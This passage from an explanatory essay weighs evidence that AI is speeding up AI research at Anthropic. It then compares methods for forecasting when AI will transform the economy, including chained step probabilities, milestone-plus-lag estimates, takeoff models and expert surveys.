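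The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

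METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". So research can speed up a great deal well before AI can replace researchers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking that possibility in an earlier risk report.

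Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Even METR, which saw it, thought much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public index also covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. A doubled pace on the index therefore doesn't mean that models are improving twice as fast at running a business or choosing a research question.

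Still, METR took no payment from Anthropic, and many of its own staff had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. A substantial acceleration is now more likely than not, though its size and cause are uncertain.

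This one report sharply changed the *AI 2027* team's forecasts, although they couldn't see most of its evidence. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this pace is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

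#### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, provided AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely.

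On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold on its own. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

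An expectation is a sensible basis for a safety rule, because by the time benchmarks show that research has sped up, the company has already done the research. But the statement adds little independent evidence, since Anthropic hasn't published its forecasts. The earlier figure was also very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

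### Where the feedback could stall

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through extra training computing and through better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from the computing they use for experiments. If these matter equally,

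improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment computing)

If the computing power available for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which fits well, but such reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) warns, in a survey of AI users, that extra tasks people do only because AI makes them easy can inflate measures of speed. The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code doesn't mean eight times as much research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half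 can't be shortened, even instant coding only doubles what the researcher can finish.

#### Computing for experiments

The estimate of a tenfold speed-up depends on how much computing researchers had for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more computing. He uses a similar formula, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment computing. With these weights, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take a 5.3-fold increase in labour if computing stayed the same, but only a 2.5-fold increase if computing also grew 2.5-fold.

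Tadepalli therefore divides METR's 80% between the two, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to experiment computing. His main caveat, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, is that he assumes the price of computing stays the same as a company uses more. If the price rises, Anthropic would have added less computing and AI would deserve more of the credit.

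The two accounts can both be right about the past. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra computing. But on Tadepalli's account, each further acceleration would need more computing for experiments as well as better models. One Anthropic researcher said the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR didn't expect experiment computing to be a significant limit over the following year. After that, the limits on chips, power and finance could slow the feedback even if the models kept improving.

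#### Judgement and checking

The other limit that researcher named is ideas. Agents in the CRUX trial ran hundreds of experiments but abandoned their best ideas too early. In a company, people can choose the direction and leave the experiments to agents, and Anthropic's results suggest that this division of labour already works well. But people can judge only so many directions, which will limit the feedback unless AI learns to choose them well.

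Training AI to choose well is hard when nobody can score the choice quickly. A researcher can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster. Testing whether it helps a very large model may take an expensive training run, and testing whether it makes the model more honest may be harder still. Results could also arrive faster than researchers can check them, as happened with the AES attack. If researchers trusted unchecked results, mistakes in one generation of models could affect the next.

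Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to take the fast forecasts seriously, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A bottleneck may also be hard to see in advance. Staff now notice limits on ideas and computing that coding used to hide.

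### Would better AI research bring everything else?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for it to practise most things. He therefore disputes the common claim that AI, if it took over AI research, would soon surpass people at everything without leaving the data centre.

Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training the chess program AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and thinks AI is in roughly that position in most other fields. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

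Better algorithms could help AI learn more from each example, but Reed replies that this doesn't help where there are no examples. An AI that uses simulation to get better at running a company has to know whether it is improving, but a simulated market contains only its designers' guesses about what customers want. If the AI optimises for a flawed test, its score will rise while its real ability does not. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

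The most promising reply is that AI researchers could invent a way for AI to learn on the job instead of teaching it every skill in advance. The AI could then pick up each skill quickly once deployed, as a talented new employee does. Reed answers that researchers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This answer is weaker than the rest of his case. Customers bring AI companies an enormous variety of problems every day, although privacy rules limit what the companies can use. A general learning method might also need testing on only some kinds of problem before it worked on others.

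Reed's objection is strongest for abilities such as negotiation and medicine, where even a brilliant AI would have to wait to see how people or living things respond. It is weakest where a computer can check the result. Claude broke HAWK without practising on working banks or governments, and an AI that was superhuman only at mathematics, programming and hacking could still do great damage. So even if automated AI research does not quickly lead to AI that can do every job, it could produce a few dangerous abilities long before then.

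### Why adoption figures can miss it

Public adoption figures are a good guide to AI's effect on ordinary work, but they give almost no warning of a rapid change inside a laboratory. Anthropic already counts as a business that uses AI, so the Census Bureau's figure for the share of businesses using AI would not change if Anthropic's research became ten times faster overnight.

Public model releases are more informative, though they lag too. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says that with only the public models, someone could reasonably have argued that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in pace. Even Anthropic acknowledged, in a filing on 2 November, that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

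Regular reports could therefore give warning if they covered how models in internal use compare with public ones, how much computing goes to experiments, and how much of the research AI does without help. METR's assessment covers some of this for one company over 11 weeks. No equivalent public series covers the industry.

Adoption still matters to this route because customers help pay for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. A collapse in sales would eventually leave its researchers with less computing power. But a company with that much cash could keep accelerating its research through several bad quarters, even as weak adoption made AI appear to be losing momentum.

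## Turning the steps into a forecast

Forecasters have two main ways to estimate whether or when a capability milestone will lead to a transformed economy. They can estimate the chance that each step succeeds by a certain date and multiply the chances, or they can estimate when the milestone will be reached and add the time the remaining steps will take. People who agree about most of the facts can still get very different answers from the two methods.

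### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be doing nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They split this into ten steps, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and multiplied the results. The table gives their figures for 2043 and 2100, and an illustration for 2043 in which the first three steps are much more likely.

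| Step | By 2043 | By 2043, first three raised | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 80% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 90% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% | 46% | 99% |
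| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **7%** | **41%** |

They gave the algorithms step only a 60% chance because AI had made slow progress on problems that should be far easier than general intelligence. Biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, for example, but after a decade of work nobody could get a simulated worm to crawl or eat.

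The second step is for developers to find a way to train AI faster than people learn. People take 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work, mostly by trying things and adjusting to the results. If researchers invented an AI shortly before 2043 that had to learn the same way, it wouldn't be a qualified chemist or lawyer until about 2073. The 2100 version omits this step because even an AI that learned this slowly would have time to finish by then.

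The 16% for cost came from comparing AI with the human brain. For chips and power, the paper treats the amount of computing AI would need as uncertain and considers seven equally likely amounts, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion. It puts the chance of building enough at 98% for the smallest amounts and under 1% for the largest. The average across all seven is 46%.

The last five steps are about events that could stop progress for years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 75%. They worried most about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. They also thought success in AI would make war more likely, because a country that was falling behind might attack before it lost its exports and military power.

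#### What has happened to the steps since

Raising the probabilities of the first three steps to 90%, 80% and 90% makes the total probability about 17 times as high. These numbers are illustrative, but there is evidence for raising all three.

Cost has changed the most. GPT-5 needed less than 1/20,000 of the lower brain estimate to do an hour of software work. The learning step also looks much easier for desk work, because models have become useful programmers after months of training instead of decades of experience, but less so for jobs that AI can practise only in the real world. Agents can now finish technical tasks that take a person a week, but they still don't learn on the job as employees do, so 90% may be too high for the algorithms step.

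Progress on the other steps has been mixed. Chip production has grown very quickly, while general-purpose robots are barely in use. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but only three and a half of the 20 years have passed.

Even if the first three steps were certain, the overall probability would be only about 10%, the product of the other seven steps' probabilities. Anyone who gives a much higher forecast for 2043 has to be more optimistic about robots, chips or the chance of avoiding a disaster, or reject the method.

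### Do long chains bias the answer?

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers for the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that the markets' figure corresponded to something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention.

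The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who avoid numbers like 90% because they seem overconfident can make anything look almost impossible by dividing it into enough stages. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 60%. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 80% for a single step will get at most about 11%.

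Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability is right given that the earlier steps succeeded. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to imagine how he would see Trump after several victories. A candidate who has survived four stages that the forecaster rated as even bets is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the candidate's chance of surviving the fifth should be better than even.

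#### Steps that succeed together

The ten AI steps have similar connections. The cost step and the chip step both depend on how much computing AI needs. For the chip step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that one AI worker would need at least 10^16 operations per second, about 60 times the highest figure for GPT-5. If AI needs much less than that, it is cheaper to run and the industry can make enough chips sooner. Someone who raises the cost step to 90% should therefore raise the chip step too. Raising the chip step from 46% to 90% increases the total from 7% to 13%.

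The risk of derailment also depends on when transformative AI would otherwise arrive. A war in 2040 can't delay something that happened in 2035, and a three-year delay that starts in 2030 need not prevent transformative AI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, and suggest that readers who expect transformative AI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimates of derailment. Raising the probabilities for the war, pandemic and depression steps to 85%, 95% and 98% would bring the total to about 17%.

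#### Other routes

A single chain of steps can also leave out other ways to reach the same result. For example, AI might direct human workers through earpieces and cameras, and so spread into physical industries before good robots exist. If the chain has a 7% chance of succeeding and an independent route has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 16%.

That route wouldn't meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, since people would still be doing the physical work, but it could easily meet Karnofsky's broader definition of transformative AI. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate for one demanding outcome, and it doesn't imply a 99.6% chance that AI won't transform the world by 2043.

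#### The reply

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected readers to suspect a trick, and they say they used conditional probabilities, which sometimes made the steps more likely. For instance, they assume that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world. They also kept the steps general, so that most don't depend on a particular technology. The main exception is their assumption that AI will run on ordinary transistors. Readers who think a step is unnecessary can set it to 100%, and those who think several steps will succeed or fail together can keep only the least likely one.

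They also cite the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method doesn't always give a tiny number. This is a good answer to the claim that ten steps can never produce a high probability, but it doesn't show that the 2043 numbers are right. The step they considered least likely has since gone far better than they expected, at least for desk work.

Another of their assumptions looks weaker than it did in 2023. They doubted that AI would do much to speed up its own development before it became transformative, because earlier technologies hadn't. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for more steam engines, yet British output per person never grew faster than 1% a year in the 1700s. Computers helped engineers design better computers without causing a sudden jump in chip progress. But METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has already sped up AI research considerably, well before it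 can replace researchers. The historical argument is still good for mines, factories and power stations.

#### A forecast without steps

Some forecasters avoid the problem by ignoring the steps completely. Karnofsky describes a report that asks what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build human-level AI, how much effort they had put in, and that they hadn't succeeded. The simplest rule of this kind says that after *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

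*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers began work on AI in 1956, so by 2021 they had gone 65 years without success. The rule gives a 19% chance of success in the following 15 years. The report started from more sceptical assumptions, and its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky also considered evidence about AI itself, and in 2021 he estimated more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

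These numbers are for AI that could automate scientific research, which is an easier target than AI that does nearly all the world's work. They are still a useful check on the ten-step product. The method uses no information about chips or robots, so it can't be very accurate, but it suggests that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few.

### Dating a milestone and adding a lag

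The alternative to multiplying is to add:

date of transformation = date of the milestone + lag

The lag depends heavily on which steps have to wait for others. Suppose AI becomes able to run a hospital pharmacy in 2030. A company then needs one year to make a product, regulators need three years to approve it, and the hospital needs two years to install equipment and two years to retrain its staff.

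| How the steps run | Years left in 2030: product / approval / equipment / staff | Lag | In use by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1 / 3 / 2 / 2 | 8 years | 2038 |
| All at once from 2030 | 1 / 3 / 2 / 2 | 3 years | 2033 |
| Approval and equipment start in 2028 | 1 / 1 / 0 / 2 | 2 years | 2032 |

The lag is the sum of the remaining steps if they run in sequence, or the length of the longest one if they run at the same time. Most real cases fall in between. For example, if regulators can't start until the product exists, development and approval might take four years in total. If the hospital can install equipment and then retrain staff during those four years, the whole project still takes four years.

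Adding up every delay in the history of a technology will usually exaggerate the lag, because some steps overlap. But using only the average length of the slowest step will underestimate it. Suppose two steps run at the same time, and each is independently equally likely to take one year or three. Each takes two years on average, but the project has to wait for whichever is slower, and that takes two and a half years on average.

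Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Adding that delay to a 2030 milestone would give a forecast of 2050 to 2070. But they warn against assuming that AI will be equally slow, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That is good evidence that individuals will try AI quickly, but weak evidence about how quickly pharmacies will adopt it.

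#### From dates to probabilities

A forecaster can get a probability from this method by using a range of dates and lags. Suppose the milestone is equally likely to come in 2029 or 2039, and the lag is equally likely to be three years or 13. If the two are independent, transformation has a 25% chance of coming in 2032, a 50% chance of coming in 2042 and a 25% chance of coming in 2052, so there is a 75% chance of it by 2042.

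The milestone date and the lag may not be independent. If the milestone comes late, firms will have had ten more years to reorganise around weaker AI, so the lag may be shorter. If a late milestone always came with the short lag and an early one with the long lag, transformation would come in 2042 either way. Connections between steps therefore matter for this method too. It also needs a way to allow for the chance that a step never finishes, which the ten-step method handles well.

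#### From some tasks to all of them

AI will learn to do different tasks at different times, so a forecaster also has to decide where the milestone begins. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate 100%.

Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, which is the computing that developers use to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. If effective compute grows at a steady rate,

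years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

where the gap is how many times more effective compute AI needs for 100% of tasks than for 20%. Davidson's central guess was a factor of 10,000. With tenfold growth each year, that would take four years. But AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can also help design chips and improve algorithms. If growth rose to 100-fold a year halfway through, the second half would take one year instead of two, and the interval would shrink to three.

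His median estimate was also about three years. By "readily automate", he meant that using AI for a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the change within a year if they made it a priority. Many won't, so the forecaster still has to add a lag for adoption to estimate how long the economy will take to go from 20% to 100% automated.

The gap is the weakest part of the model, because nobody has measured it. At tenfold growth per year, a gap of 100 instead of 10,000 would make the interval two years, and a gap of a million would make it six. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has independently replicated or systematically stress-tested the model. The model's most useful result is that the later stages of automation could pass faster than the earlier ones, so a forecaster who assumes today's pace will continue may expect full automation much too late.

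### When AI researchers expect the milestones

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their median forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

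AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap shouldn't be read as the time that researchers expect society to take to adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues disagree, saying that the later date requires economic deployment as well as ability. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks.

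Wording and context must therefore explain nearly all of the gap. The people who answered about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, which may have reminded them how much each involves. Some probably found it hard to set aside the laws and reluctant patients that would stand in the way of an automated surgeon. Even different ways of asking about the same milestone moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is good evidence that researchers' intuitions about these dates are unstable, but we can't learn anything reliable about the lag from the 69-year gap.

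The answers also changed quickly. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. By 2023, they had moved 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively. Even those answers came before agents could do much useful work, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

#### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a regular panel of experts in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed much more about specific achievements. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. That question was only about AI's ability, so even the high forecasts are weak evidence of how fast businesses will change.

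The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting questions need a precise test to decide who was right, and Sarma and colleagues think this leads to easier targets and earlier dates than broader definitions would. But the target doesn't explain why the date moved nearly four decades earlier. The old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away doesn't explain it either, because then the date would have moved later.

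Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not expect the current approach to produce human-level AI soon. He argues that language models lack the necessary understanding of the physical world and ability to plan. In 2024 he said that reaching human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer.

Google DeepMind founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis expect AGI sooner, but they define it differently. According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the most creative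 scientists. He has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

Hassabis has therefore given a slightly later date for a much harder target. Both men deserve to be taken seriously because they have seen unreleased models, but they also help run a company that benefits from excitement about AI. More importantly for the economy, both forecasts are about what a system can do. Legg could be right about 2028 even if the system were too expensive for most jobs. The system Hassabis describes could rediscover relativity and still be unable to do physical work such as unloading a van.

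### What economists expect to follow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) connects forecasts of AI capabilities to forecasts of economic growth. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents chose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. AI can run partly autonomous research laboratories in the moderate scenario and surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

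Economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. So most of them expected AI to become far more capable within about four years. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group, including the AI experts, expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

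Even if AI progress were rapid, the experts expected growth of only around 4% a year, similar to America's in the 1950s and 1960s and far below the 30% that some economic models produce. They thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, which would be a very large change for workers.

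These forecasts could easily be wrong. Most respondents answered before agents improved sharply in 2026, and a median can leave out a small chance of an extreme outcome. Economists have also never seen AI that surpasses people at physical work, so their 4% forecast may rely too heavily on past growth rates.

Their disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Better forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone would therefore leave most of it unresolved. Two people could accept Hassabis's date of 2029, for example. One might expect a lag of four years because AI will help with its own deployment, while the other might expect 15 because robots, power stations and approvals will take that long. The first would expect a transformed economy in 2033 and the second in 2044, a year after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's deadline.
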